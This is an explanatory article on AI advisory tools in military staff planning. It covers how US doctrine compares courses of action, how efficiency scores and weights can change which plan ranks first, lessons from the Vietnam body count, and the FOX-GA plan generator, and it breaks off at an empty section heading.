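# AI Advisers in Military Planning: How Staff Officers Use Simulated Efficiency Scores for Maneuver Plans

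## Where an AI adviser enters military planning

An AI adviser for military planning is software that drafts plans for moving and using forces, runs them in a computer simulation, scores the results and recommends one plan to the officers at a headquarters. The officers may accept, change or reject the recommendation. Researchers have built prototypes since the 1990s, and US commands have used newer versions in exercises since 2025. The software has to fit a planning procedure that armies wrote for people working with maps and paper.

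### The staff and its seven steps

A commander's staff officers gather information, develop plans and give advice. One person commanding several thousand soldiers cannot also track enemy movements, fuel stocks, road conditions and orders from above. Armies therefore assign each staff section part of the information and have it give its judgements to the commander, as an October 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks described. A battalion or brigade staff typically has officers for intelligence, operations, logistics and communications, with specialists for artillery and engineering.

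Staff officers produce courses of action (COAs). A COA is one possible plan for carrying out a mission, including details such as which units advance along which routes. For example, a brigade might have orders to seize a river crossing by dawn. In one COA, two battalions advance up the northern road while a third stays in reserve. In another, the brigade feints on the road and sends its main force along a forest track to the south. Either plan might work, but they would fail in different ways.

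The US Army turns an order into a plan through the military decision-making process (MDMP). Its seven steps are receipt of the mission, mission analysis, course of action (COA) development, COA analysis, COA comparison, COA approval, and the production of orders. In mission analysis, the staff examines the tasks, the forces available, the constraints, the likely enemy actions and the assumptions it will have to rely on. According to *ATP 5-0.2-1*, a 2020 US Army staff guide, the commander ends this step by approving the criteria for judging COAs, before the staff has developed any, and issuing an initial commander's intent, a short statement of what the operation must achieve and why.

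During course of action (COA) development, the staff creates the options. Officers compare their own strength with the enemy's, choose where to make the main effort, assign units to tasks and draw the result on a map. Following doctrine, they then check whether each option is feasible, acceptable, suitable, complete and distinguishable from the others. Feasibility is close to viability, the term used in tests of planning software for whether the force could carry out the plan with the units, fuel, time and equipment it has. Requiring distinguishable options guards against an old staff habit of presenting one real plan beside two slight variations.

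COA analysis is better known as wargaming. The staff plays a COA against likely enemy actions to find its weaknesses, usually around a large map, with the intelligence officer playing the enemy. Each turn has an action, a reaction and a counteraction. In the invented example, the southern force enters the forest, the enemy shells the track, and the brigade answers with its own artillery and moves its engineers forward. A recorder notes where each unit is and when. Around the fourth turn, the logistics officer may notice that the bridging trucks will reach the river two hours after the infantry. Under doctrine, the staff should wargame each COA on its own merits and compare them only in the next step.

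For the comparison many staffs use a decision matrix, a table of criteria with weights. Suppose the brigade rates each plan from 1 to 3, higher being better, and gives speed a weight of 2 and the other criteria a weight of 1:

| Criterion | Weight | Northern road | Forest track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Low losses | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Simplicity | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Weighted total | | 10 | 8 |

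The road has the higher total. If the commander cares more about losses and moves the double weight to that criterion, the track comes out ahead, 9 to 8. Staffs were turning plans into single numbers long before anyone offered them software to do it, and those numbers have always depended on choices made earlier in the process.

In the last two steps, the commander approves, alters or rejects what the staff recommends, and the staff writes the orders. In practice, a division in combat repeats the sequence through its daily meetings. In the U.S. Army's *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (LSCO is large-scale combat operations), the daily update briefing serves as a new mission analysis, and a plans working group develops courses of action. The staff in such a headquarters would use an AI adviser every day.

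Other armies divide the work differently. The Norwegian Army's planning process has five stages. Staffs compare COAs in the third but conduct a complete wargame only in the fourth, after the commander has approved a concept, so the rejected COAs are never fully wargamed.

### Why staffs want help

The usual complaint about manual wargaming is that it takes too long. At the US Army's Command and General Staff College, games run with dice get through about two turns in an exercise day. DVIDS, the US military's own news service, reports in *More than a buzzword* that students and instructors there built an AI-enabled version, and that 32 students used it to play nine turns in a day, at around 20 minutes a turn. Playing more turns lets a staff follow more branches of a plan, but the college gave no measurement of whether the students' plans were better.

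Conventional computer simulation has not solved the problem either. *Simulation-Based Decision Support for Military Planning* (Seehuus, Rise and colleagues, 2019) describes how cadets at the Norwegian Military Academy wargame on a detailed simulator. Each group gets 10 to 12 hours and needs other groups to help operate the units, including the enemy's. All that effort goes into one course of action, which the group has already chosen, so a staff with a deadline will not repeat it for three options, let alone thirty.

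Slow wargaming also leaves assumptions untested. In Army doctrine, an assumption is something the staff accepts as true without proof because planning cannot continue otherwise. The staff guide gives the example of a division commander who assumes that a battalion from the United States will be available in 30 days. That assumption depends on others about preparation, loading and travel time, usable ports, weather and enemy interference. The guide warns that an unstated assumption may be more dangerous than a stated one that proves wrong. Rerunning the plan with the battalion ten days late would show the staff how much the date matters, but a staff that wargames by hand rarely has time to do this.

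The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues in *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* that the present staff system, whose roots go back 200 years to Napoleon, is too slow for modern war and should be replaced by smaller staffs with AI support.

Some planning problems may come from poor habits and too little training. In *Military Decision-Making Process*, Kuczynski (2023) introduced an Army handbook written to reverse poor planning habits that observers kept seeing in exercises, and reported that staffs did better when they had trained in the process beforehand. The Center for Army Lessons Learned adds that errors made early in the process cause more trouble as planning continues. Simulation software would not obviously help with these errors, because a mistaken assumption from mission analysis would go into every simulated battle.

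A deeper objection is that commanders adapt to surprises partly by drawing on what they learned while making the plan, as Seehuus and colleagues point out. If this is right, a staff that receives a finished plan in a minute misses some of that learning, even when the plan is good. How much it misses probably depends on what kind of help the software gives.

### Passive, active and cooperative support

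Seehuus and colleagues use a classification of decision support systems based on how much of the solution the computer supplies. A passive system provides data and displays, and its users design the solution. An active system produces solutions, and so performs a large part of the decision process. A cooperative system offers possible solutions, and its users can modify them and decide which to follow.

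The prototype SWAP (Simulation-supported Wargaming for Analysis of Plans) is mostly passive. An officer sketches a course of action (COA) on a digital map, and the program simulates it and displays movement, losses, fuel and ammunition. SWAP never proposes a COA, but it has some active features, such as suggesting routes and good vantage points. Most real tools mix passive and active features.

An advisory tool is software that proposes, scores or ranks courses of action (COAs) and leaves the choice to people. Such a tool is nominally cooperative, but whether it works that way depends on the staff as well as the program. It is cooperative if officers have the time and knowledge to examine a recommended plan in detail, but it is in effect an active system if they have only ten minutes and cannot see how the score was calculated.

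### The advisory cycle

An advisory tool works through a cycle of inputs, plan generation, simulation, score, recommendation, human revision and decision. Suppose the invented brigade has one.

The staff first enters the mission, the terrain, its own units with their positions and supplies, an estimate of the enemy, and any limits from higher headquarters. It also sets the scoring rule, the formula that turns simulated results such as losses, ground and time into one number. Some of the data can come straight from existing systems. For instance, SWAP reads the list of units from a standard file that a command-and-control system can export.

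The tool then generates plans, say 60 of them, and discards 12 because the units would run out of fuel. The remaining 48 go into a constructive simulation, a computer model in which simulated units move and fight under programmed rules. Chance affects each battle, so the tool simulates every plan 200 times, for a total of 9,600 runs. The scoring rule gives each plan an efficiency score, usually a measure of what the plan achieves relative to the resources it uses up. The tool ranks the plans by score and recommends the top one.

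During revision, the engineer officer sees that the recommended plan sends a tank battalion over a farm bridge that has no weight limit in the map data. She enters a limit of 30 tonnes and runs the simulation again, and the plan drops to ninth. The first result was a brittle recommendation, meaning one that is poor because the tool's model leaves out something that matters. The staff repeats this process as many times as it can, then takes its advice to the commander, who decides.

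The AI-assisted planning cycle covers the part of the military decision-making process (MDMP) that runs from mission analysis to course of action (COA) approval, but it merges two of the steps in between. Doctrine separates wargaming from comparison so that the staff understands each plan before ranking any of them. An advisory tool does both at once, since the simulation runs that expose a plan's weaknesses also produce its score. Officers can therefore read the ranking without having watched any of the simulated battles. This appeals to a busy staff, but the main concern is that they may choose between plans they don't yet understand.

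The cycle is practical only if the simulation runs fast enough. Seehuus and colleagues had 52 cadets plan battalion operations both with SWAP and by traditional means, with two hours for each. The simulation ran at about seven times real time, which was too slow for the cadets to simulate several courses of action and still finish a briefing. They would also have preferred to sketch the first moves, simulate those, and use the result to decide what to do next, rather than run a whole plan at once.

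### From prototypes to programmes

The idea of automating these steps is about three decades old. In the late 1990s, a US prototype named FOX-GA generated battle plans with a genetic algorithm. CADET, which Kott and colleagues described in 2002, turned a broad COA into a detailed schedule of tasks. In Sweden, Schubert and colleagues built a system that they described in publications from 2010 and 2017. It simulated many different COAs, looked for the factors that mattered most and suggested the best plan. Those steps make up most of the advisory cycle. SWAP grew out of Norwegian demonstrators from the 2010s.

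Large language models, which generate text and can interpret orders written in ordinary prose, brought in new suppliers and much publicity. The programmes that followed are at very different stages, and official announcements do not always make clear which stage each has reached.

The Maven Smart System, now in operational use, gives US headquarters a shared picture of operations. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon effort that began in 2017 by applying AI to drone video. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) told Congress in May that the system had more than 50,000 users and had supported Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran. Cameron Stanley is the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, so this account comes from the programme's own leadership. He reports targets struck, numbers of users and time saved, but gives no evidence on whether the system can tell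 a good maneuver plan from a bad one.

In September 2025 the Army's Southern European Task Force, Africa, used Maven while wargaming crisis plans in Vicenza, Italy. The AI's role was passive support, in the terms above. It helped planners search data, answer questions about doctrine and prototype simulations, as Military Times' *Army Southern European Task Force, Africa turns to AI for wargaming* (2025) reported. People still moved pieces across maps and argued about the outcomes, and they explored what they would do if the AI went offline.

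Thunderforge comes closer to the full cycle. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, awarded the prototype contract to Scale AI in March 2025, with Anduril and Microsoft as partners. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe would receive it first. Two months later, the Indo-Pacific command was preparing to use it in the second half of Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise against a simulated enemy. Bob Stephenson, the command's director of requirements and resources, described its role there as modelling, simulation and COA assessment in Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025). A working headquarters therefore planned to use Thunderforge to assess COAs, but there is no public record of how the assessments turned out.

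The public claims for Thunderforge come largely from its maker, Scale AI. In a company blog post, *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, Tadross and Jonker (2026) wrote that agents, which are AI programs that carry out tasks in several steps, "will be designed" to run thousands of physics-based simulations overnight, a capability still planned at the time. On a sponsored page, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, the company also offers to cut strategic and operational planning time by 36%. The news aggregator Newsroom America relayed a narrower claim in *Media Monitor* (2026), that an unnamed defence research organisation had found planning teams completed *mission analysis* 36% faster, with work at least as good as that of control groups. Mission analysis is the second of seven planning steps. Finishing it faster is useful, but the figure comes from a vendor and,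 even at face value, covers none of the steps in which a staff develops, wargames and compares COAs.

Agent Network is newer and broader. The Department of War (formerly the US Department of Defense) launched it in June 2026 with its Pacific, Southern and European commands. In the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, officials described agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options within seconds. They stressed that the system does not select or strike targets on its own and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. Elsewhere, the department says Agent Network covers everything from campaign planning to carrying out strikes, but the launch announcement focuses on targeting and does not mention simulating or scoring maneuver plans. The department also promises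 testing "throughout development and fielding", which suggests that the system was unfinished at launch. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026) reported continuing concern about the power and governance of such agents.

Other American work is openly experimental, including COA-GPT, a testbed that the Army Research Laboratory took to a large exercise in California in July 2026, and the Air Force's DASH experiments, which compare software with human planners. Palantir, the main contractor for Maven, has demonstrated a chatbot that responds to a request for COAs by proposing an airstrike, long-range artillery or a ground team, according to NDTV's *US Military Could Use AI Chatbots For War Planning, Palantir Demo Suggests*. Someone outside the company would have to test the product to establish how well it works, and the demonstration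 showed no simulated runs or scores to support the options.

### Work outside the United States

Park, Shim and Kim (2026), from South Korea's defence ministry, a university and the state's defence research agency, present one of the fuller published designs in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*. They sort earlier systems into three families. Rule-based systems apply written doctrine and expert knowledge, and officers can follow their reasoning. End-to-end models learn to turn raw data directly into an output, which makes them fast but hard to explain. The third family mixes various kinds of machine learning and adapts better, but it has problems with explanation, security and robustness.

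Park and colleagues argue that most research concentrates on the technology or the simulation and neglects the steps that staffs actually follow. They propose an architecture based on those steps. A language model reads the higher headquarters' plan during mission analysis, other models combine images, text and sensor data into an estimate of the enemy, and different levels of command use different wargaming models. Park and colleagues emphasize the enemy estimate because a plan based on a wrong prediction of what the enemy will do may fail however well the later steps work. Their motive is partly demographic, since South Korea expects to have fewer soldiers covering larger areas. They acknowledge that secrecy makes it difficult to judge how mature existing systems are in any country.

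That caution applies most to China. A joint report by Strider Technologies and the Special Competitive Studies Project, quoted by Defense One in 2025, found that Chinese companies were developing AI for combat simulation and assisted decision making, and that some already had military contracts. According to War on the Rocks, Chinese procurement documents present decision support partly as a way to make up for perceived weaknesses in the officer corps. These contracts and documents are evidence of intent and spending, but not of how well the systems work or whether Chinese staffs trust them.

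Most of the public evidence from NATO is of trials. In October 2026 the US Army reported that its III Armored Corps had tested AI tools in a planning exercise with British and Polish partners, which Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* discusses. A month earlier, NATO personnel had used AI to write exercise material, not to choose a plan. In DVIDS's *Avenger Triad 25 Concludes, Validating Allied Interoperability for Large-Scale Combat Operations*, a Polish brigadier general at NATO's land headquarters said that AI-supported tools speed up planning, but he was speaking about supply and gave no figures. Scale AI is also seeking NATO's business. Its advertising suggests more than its discussion draft from July 2026, which described the American systems on which it bases its offer as "piloted today".

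## Deciding what the efficiency score measures

Before an advisory tool can rank plans, the staff has to define a good result. The commander's intent for the invented brigade might be to seize the river crossing by dawn, so that the division can pass through, and to keep the brigade fit to fight again within two days. A simulation cannot use that intent as written. It produces quantities such as vehicles lost, kilometres gained and hours elapsed, so the staff has to decide which of them represent the intent and how much weight to give each.

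### From intent to formula

Staffs usually start from a list of criteria. In Marine Corps University's *4-58 COA Eval Criteria*, part of a planning course, a commander lists tempo, risk, logistics, political or international considerations, how well the plan deals with the enemy's centers of gravity, and likely friendly casualties. A simulator can count casualties and give some measure of tempo, but it probably has no output for political considerations. A staff that turns the list into a scoring rule therefore tends to keep only the criteria the simulator can measure.

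Suppose the brigade staff chooses three outcomes: the share of the brigade's own strength still able to fight at the end, the share of the enemy's strength removed, and the share of the required ground gained. Percentages put all three on one scale. A poor scale can spoil the result. In one technique from the U.S. Army's 2020 staff guide, officers give every plan a small number on each criterion, with 1 being best, and add the numbers. The Army warns that this can make one gallon of fuel equal to one casualty. In another technique, they give the worst plan on each criterion 0 and the best 100, and score the others in proportion. This preserves the relative size of the differences within a criterion but takes more arithmetic.

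The usual way to combine the outcomes is a weighted sum, as in the decision matrix:

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

Here x₁, x₂ and x₃ are a plan's results on the three outcomes, as fractions, and w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the weights, which add up to 1. The main alternative is a ratio of gain to loss:

E = G ÷ L

G might be the ground gained and L the strength lost. This is closer to what people usually mean by efficiency. A tool can also offer a choice of scoring rules, as FOX-GA did with its two modes.

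In a weighted sum, enough of one outcome makes up for a shortage of any other, so a plan that wrecks the brigade can still score highest if it gains enough ground. Staffs can prevent this with hard limits, which are conditions a plan must meet before it gets a score. Doctrine's tests of feasibility, acceptability and suitability already work this way. Officers reject a plan that fails any of them, although they should first try to repair minor faults. A scoring rule might require a plan to gain at least half the ground and keep every route out of the hospital district. Under the first limit, a plan that gains 49% of the ground fails while one that gains 51% passes, so near misses are worth reviewing before officers discard them.

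### Three plans, three winners

Suppose the tool simulates three plans for the brigade, without any hard limits, and the staff tries three scoring rules on the results.

| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own strength kept | 85% | 70% | 98% |
| Enemy strength removed | 40% | 60% | 5% |
| Ground gained | 60% | 90% | 10% |
| Score with equal weights | 0.617 | **0.733** | 0.377 |
| Score with weights 0.70, 0.15, 0.15 | **0.745** | 0.715 | 0.709 |
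| Ground gained per unit of strength lost | 4 | 3 | **5** |

With equal weights, plan A scores (0.85 + 0.40 + 0.60) ÷ 3, or 0.617, and B leads easily. If the staff gives a weight of 0.70 to keeping its own strength and 0.15 to each of the other two measures, A scores 0.595 + 0.060 + 0.090, or 0.745, and takes the lead. If the score is instead the ratio of ground gained to strength lost, plan C wins. It gains 10 points of ground and loses 2 points of strength, for a ratio of 5, while A gains 60 and loses 15, for a ratio of 4.

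Plan C is a failure because the brigade stays almost intact only by hardly attacking, and nobody crosses the river. A ratio takes no account of how much a plan achieves, and a plan in which the brigade never left its assembly area would have no losses to divide by. Requiring a plan to take at least half the ground eliminates C, after which A leads B by 4 to 3. The ratio still doesn't show how much more strength the brigade would lose by going further, which a commander probably wants to know. Moving from A to B loses another 15 points of strength and gains another 30 points of ground, or two points of ground for each point of strength.

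Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how many soldiers each point of strength represents. In a brigade of 4,000, one point is 40 soldiers. Gaining one more percent of the ground offsets the loss of those 40 under equal weights, but it takes nearly five percent under the cautious weights. Running more simulations will not show which rate is correct. A commander whose brigade must fight again in two days has reason to be cautious, while one whose division is waiting to cross may accept heavier losses, if they have the authority to take that risk. Anyone who enters the weights is making this judgement, including a contractor who sets the defaults.

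### Testing a ranking by varying the weights

The simplest test is to change one weight and see whether the ranking of the plans changes. If the weight on own strength rises from zero and the other two weights split the remainder equally, Plan B leads until the weight reaches 0.625, Plan A leads from there to about 0.77, and Plan C leads above that. A commander who likes A because it is careful with soldiers would get C, the plan that fails, by setting that weight slightly too high. This is a good reason to include the limit on ground. The thresholds are also approximate, because each simulated result is an average with some chance error.

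Changing one weight at a time can miss a smaller combined change in several weights that would also change which plan scores highest. *A Prototype Aid for Evaluating Alternative Courses of Action for Tactical Engagement* (Kibler, Watson and colleagues, 1978) describes a program for US Army division staffs that calculated the smallest combined change in the weights at which the leading plan would tie with another. The program measured the size of a change by adding the squares of the changes in each weight.

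Applied to the equal weights in the example, this method gives weights of roughly 0.61 for own strength, 0.25 for enemy losses and 0.14 for ground, at which A ties with B. The commander then considers whether these weights could also describe his or her priorities. If they clearly could not, B's lead holds even though the original weights were rough. If they could, Kibler and colleagues advised thinking harder, gathering more information or accepting that there was no basis for preferring either plan.

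In the same test on the cautious weights, Plan A's nearest rival is C, which ties with it at weights of about 0.76, 0.13 and 0.11. B has the second-highest score, so a staff that looked only at the scores would have mistaken B for the nearest rival.

### Getting weights out of a commander

Kibler and colleagues weight each factor by how much the difference between the worst and best plans on that factor matters to the mission. They thought commanders should not be asked how important a factor is in general. A commander will probably say casualties are very important, but casualties deserve no weight if every plan does equally well on them.

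Suppose the staff keeps the weights at 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15 but rescales each outcome so that the worst of the three plans gets 0 and the best gets 100. Plan C now scores 70, A scores 56 and B scores 30. The winner has changed from A to C, although the weights and the simulated results are the same. The plans differ by up to 28 points in own strength and up to 80 in ground. Stretching both differences to 100 makes the weight on own strength count for much more than it did before. A commander who said only "70% on losses" would not have known that the choice of scale could decide which plan wins.

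Kibler and colleagues' aid ran on an IBM 5100, an early portable computer, and used multi-attribute utility assessment, a method for combining separate judgements of value into one number. It had 24 factors in five categories covering terrain, enemy forces, own forces, weather and risk. For each factor, the officer scored the best plan 100, the worst 0 and any others in between. Within each category, the officer then ranked the differences between best and worst by importance, gave the most important a weight of 100, and weighted the rest as percentages of it. Finally, the officer compared the top factors from each category, and the weights were scaled to match. If three weather factors had weights of 100, 80 and 30 and weather as a whole received 50, their weights became 50, 40 and 15. The program then calculated the weighted sum.

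In May 1978, the Army tested the aid with officers at Fort Leavenworth and kept data from eleven of them. The officers found it easy to score the plans but hard to set the weights. Six of them worked on a detailed defensive scenario, and on average 17% of their weights broke the rules by applying to factors on which the officer had scored all the plans equally. The share fell from 22% on the first attempt to 13% on the second, so practice seems to have helped. Ten officers used both a paper and a computer version. Their scores for the plans correlated only moderately between the two versions, at 0.63 on average, yet eight of the ten ended up with the same ranking both times. Rankings can evidently stay the same despite considerable noise in the inputs, at least when there are three plans and they differ clearly.

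There is less evidence that the aid improved decisions. Eight officers ranked the plans by their own judgement before and after using the aid, and only one changed the order. The officers listed more factors afterwards, but they had just worked through a list of 24.

The aid's logic also conflicts with the order of work in doctrine. In the U.S. Army's *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014), the chief of staff estimates the weights early, when the criteria are set, and the commander adjusts or approves them. This keeps anyone from tuning the weights to favour a particular plan, because the plans do not exist yet. But if the weights depend on how far the plans differ, nobody can set them properly that early. One way round this is to have the commander agree rates of exchange in advance, such as how much ground would justify losing another 40 soldiers, and to calculate the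 weights from those once the results are in.

Staffs also make simpler mistakes. In 2016 the Army amended the manual partly to correct errors in how to weight criteria. The U.S. Army's *Planning and Orders Production* (2022) has since replaced the manual's planning chapters. In the Army Chemical Review, Schropfer (2016) worked through common mistakes using matrices in which the plan with the lowest total is preferred. In one, plan A is worse than plan B on three of the four criteria, but the two tie at 18 because the remaining criterion has a weight of 6.

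More elaborate methods have followed. Minutolo (2003), in *Use of Analytic Hierarchy Process Modeling in the Military Decision Making Process*, proposed a technique in which people compare criteria two at a time and a calculation converts the comparisons into weights. Radovanović, Živković and Crnogorac (2025), in *Application of Decision-Making Support Model in the Operations Planning Process*, derived weights for a brigade attack from the relationships between ranked criteria, then ranked the plans by their distance from the average solution. Both papers present their method as a way to make the choice more objective or less subjective. Such methods can help organize a commander's answers, and comparing criteria in pairs can expose contradictions in those answers. But someone still has to supply the answers, and the calculation would work equally well with a contractor's preferences.

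### What scores tend to leave out

Leaving an outcome out of a scoring rule has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero, but is much harder to notice. The main score in COA-GPT, the Army Research Laboratory's testbed, adds 10 points when the force eliminates an enemy unit or seizes key terrain, and subtracts 10 when a friendly unit is lost or retreats. The testbed also counts casualties on each side. Gallitelli (2025), an Italian Army major, objects in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* that these measures omit the will of the enemy and of civilians, how the people involved perceive success, and long-term consequences. A plan that kills the most enemy soldiers may score best even when an envelopment would have won with less fighting.

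The arithmetic supports him. Under that rule, a plan that destroys five enemy units and loses four of its own nets 10 points, the same as a plan that takes one piece of key terrain without a fight. The penalty for retreat would also count against a feint that ends in a planned withdrawal. Both faults come from the weights, which a staff could change in an afternoon, but other omissions are harder to fix.

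Civilian harm is the most serious omission. If the simulation contains no civilians, a term for civilian deaths will be zero for every plan, and the staff may wrongly conclude that the plans are safe for civilians. None of the 24 factors in Kibler and colleagues' aid concerned civilians. A hard limit on routes or on artillery near a town does not require simulated civilians, so it is probably better than a scoring term where the simulation models civilians poorly. Officers still have to compare the harm that the remaining plans would do.

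Scores also tend to leave out what happens after the simulated battle. Plan B keeps 70% of the brigade, but that figure is the same whether the reserve is fresh or has spent the night fighting in the forest. Under the 2014 manual, staffs should prefer a plan that leaves the force well placed for future operations and able to meet unexpected threats. A count of surviving vehicles measures this only in part. Surprise affects the score only if the simulated enemy can be deceived. If the enemy reacts to every move with perfect information, a feint will appear to waste fuel.

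Political purpose may not fit into the formula at all. If the division needs the crossing so that a government can bring aid to the far bank, destroying the town to take the crossing defeats that purpose, even if the division gains 90% of the ground.

Some planners deliberately leave out factors such as public sentiment and enemy resolve. In *Risk-Decision Methodology*, Brender (2025) advises staffs to avoid these and compare plans by how far they reduce measurable risks. Brender, a retired US Army major who has taught the planning process, accepts that enemy will is real but points out that soldiers can break it only indirectly, for example by destroying troops and equipment, which a staff can count. This advice is sensible for a brigade attacking a tank battalion, but it assumes that destroying enough troops will break the enemy's will, an assumption that failed badly in Vietnam.

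### The body count

In Normandy in 1944, Allied commanders could judge progress by the ground they held and the Germans they killed or captured, because both led towards victory. *No Sure Victory* (Daddis, 2009), a history of how the US Army measured progress in Vietnam, contrasts this with a war that had no clear front lines, where holding terrain no longer showed who was winning. The Army could still count enemy dead. According to The New Republic's *The Vietnamization of Afghanistan*, Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, later explained that the counts were part of a strategy to reach a "crossover point" at which the enemy's casualties would exceed what it could sustain.

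Daddis set out to correct the oversimplified account that the Army relied on this one false number. One directive from the American headquarters in Saigon listed 110 measures, according to DocsTeach, and Askonas (2017), in *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V*, wrote that the headquarters took in more than 180 in total. Askonas also argued that its estimates of enemy dead were probably within 15 or 20% of the truth. American leaders made a larger mistake in interpreting the number. They greatly underestimated how many deaths North Vietnam would accept, and how far its forces could limit their losses by choosing when to fight.

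The count did its worst damage in the field, where superiors judged officers by it. Commanders typically held their posts for six or twelve months, which gave them time to report many enemy dead but not to build local support for a government. Some units went on unnecessary missions or counted bodies twice. During Operation Speedy Express, the 9th Division reported 10,899 enemy dead but recovered only 748 weapons, about one for every fifteen bodies. Its methods infuriated officials working to win over the countryside, but the division's commander received a promotion. Askonas cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Gallitelli cites a later study by General Douglas Kinnard in which only 2% of American commanders considered the count an effective measure of success.

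Gallitelli treats COA-GPT's count of enemy casualties as a possible repeat of this error. The comparison is fair, except that a simulator counts the dead in its own battles exactly, so the danger doesn't come from inflated reports. It comes from software that searches for high-scoring plans, which makes the score a target from the beginning. If the score differs at all from the commander's purpose, the search can find plans that score well without serving that purpose.

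### What staffs do without a score

Staffs already use cruder scoring rules, so none of this shows that they would do better without an efficiency score. Marine Corps University's *6-16 Rank Comparison* teaches officers to favour the plan whose ranks add up to the lowest total, on the grounds that this reduces bias. The Dupuy Institute, a research group that specialises in quantitative studies of combat, points out that US doctrine has no formal method for estimating combat power and leaves it largely to judgement. When a staff follows the old habit of padding out one real plan with alternatives, the real one is usually what the commander directed, as Brender describes. The commander's preference then decides the choice, although the matrix doesn't list it as a criterion.

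Gallitelli calls metrics indispensable for working out what forces a task needs, but he objects to treating them as predictions of who will win.

The Army's own manual is more sceptical of totals. It tells planners to avoid "reaching conclusions from a quantitative analysis of subjective weights" and suggests that comparing plans criterion by criterion is probably more useful than comparing sums. This is good advice for three plans, and a commander can learn more from the table above than from any of its bottom three rows. It is less practical for the 48 plans that the brigade's tool simulated earlier, since nobody will read 48 columns before dawn. The staff need some rule to shorten the list, and if the rule is explicit, the logistics officer can at least object that the weight on losses is too low, change it, and see whether the ranking changes.

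Nine of the eleven officers at Fort Leavenworth said the 1978 aid would help in the classroom by identifying the factors on which a student and an instructor disagreed. They objected to using it in the field because it was complex and took too long. Modern software does most of the arithmetic, but staff officers still need time to argue about the weights.

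## Generating maneuver plans and running them through simulation

Once the staff has agreed on a scoring rule, the tool cannot simulate every possible plan, because even a crude description of a brigade attack, covering little more than which battalions go where and how to use the reserve, allows billions of combinations. A plan generator has to pick out the few thousand worth simulating.

The best-documented generator is FOX-GA, a US prototype from the late 1990s. *FOX-GA* (Hayes and Schlabach, 1998) describes it in enough detail to follow a plan from start to finish. The prototype handled a single scenario, in which a mechanized infantry brigade attacks an enemy battalion.

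### How FOX-GA produced a plan

FOX-GA reduced the map to a box of ground crossed by a few broad routes, usually two to five, from the brigade's assembly areas to its objectives. Lines of defensible terrain cut across the routes, and each crossing was a choke point. Units moved only from one choke point to another. A box with three routes and four lines has only twelve choke points.

A plan set which battalions would start on each route and in what order. It also gave general instructions, such as how to share out resources, when to bypass the enemy and how readily to commit the reserve. The program stored these choices as ten variables in a string of 36 bits, which allowed about 45 billion valid plans. The simulator's rules governed everything after the start, so the same plan could lead to very different battles against different enemies.

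FOX-GA searched these plans with a genetic algorithm, a method that imitates evolution. It began with a population of random plans. In each generation it paired every plan with another at random, cut both codes at the same random point and swapped the ends, a step known as crossover. Suppose the codes had only eight bits, the first four for the formation and the last four for the reserve's instructions. The parents 1101|0010 and 0110|1011 would produce the children 1101|1011 and 0110|0010, each combining one parent's formation with the other's use of the reserve. The program also applied mutation, flipping a single random bit at a rate of 2.5%, which could introduce features that neither parent had.

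The simulator then ran each new plan through six battles, one against each of six enemy plans that the designers had written in advance to represent typical options. At every time step, it found the choke points that held units from both sides. It calculated the losses there from the force ratio, the strength of one side divided by that of the other, using a traditional method based on historical studies of combat. Combat rules then determined whether units stayed in place or moved one point forward, back or sideways. A battle ended when the fighting stopped or after 20 steps.

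FOX-GA then averaged the plan's results over the six battles to produce a score, which Hayes and Schlabach call fitness. Fitness depended on the strength each side had left and, in one of the two scoring modes, on the ground gained or lost. Averaging favours plans that cope with a range of enemy actions, but it also treats the six enemy plans as equally likely and can hide a very poor result against one of them. A plan that scores 0.8 against five of them and 0.1 against the sixth averages 0.68, so it ranks above a plan that scores 0.65 against all six.

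Genetic algorithms tend to fill the population with near-copies of the best plan found so far, which doesn't help a staff that wants real alternatives. Hayes and Schlabach dealt with this by treating plans as different only if their starting formations differed, because officers saw them that way. From each group of two parents and two children, the program kept the best plan and then the next best with a different formation, which in effect built doctrine's requirement for distinguishable options into the search.

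At the end, the officer saw the 10 to 20 best plans, reassessed them and kept three to five for detailed work. An officer who liked none of them could change settings such as the acceptable risk and run the program again.

### Speed, quality and the case for a coarse model

FOX-GA evaluated about 3,000 plans a minute on a workstation of the time. Hayes and Schlabach compared this with the 10 to 15 minutes that a staff typically needs to wargame one friendly plan against one enemy plan. At that rate, a staff would need at least 3,000 hours to wargame the 18,000 battles that the program simulated in a minute. But the comparison overstates the software's advantage, because officers who wargame by hand also notice problems of timing, supply and coordination that a force ratio cannot measure.

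Hayes and Schlabach also compared FOX-GA's genetic algorithm with two other search programs they built, which used the same simulator and scoring rule. One generated random plans. The other used hill climbing, which makes small changes to a plan and keeps those that raise its score. Both FOX-GA and hill climbing found far better plans than random search. Hill climbing returned plans with 45 different formations and FOX-GA only 23, but FOX-GA had the better plan within any given formation. Hayes and Schlabach preferred the smaller, better set. Since "better" meant a higher score in FOX-GA's own simulator, the test compared search methods and provided no evidence about real battles. They had yet to carry out a detailed evaluation with officers.

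FOX-GA needed a coarse simulator because detailed ones, built for training, could take several hours to simulate a single battle. Even at one hour per battle, a detailed simulator would have needed two years to run the battles that FOX-GA simulated in a minute. Hayes and Schlabach also argued that a highly accurate simulation would probably have been counterproductive, because officers needed several reasonable options quickly and would work out the details afterwards. Even the coarse simulator took about 95% of the programming effort.

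Their argument is strongest when the model's errors affect all plans alike. If the simulator underestimates every plan's losses by a tenth, the ranking may well still be correct, but it may be wrong if the simulator omits something on only one route, such as the farm bridge's weight limit.

### What faster computers have changed

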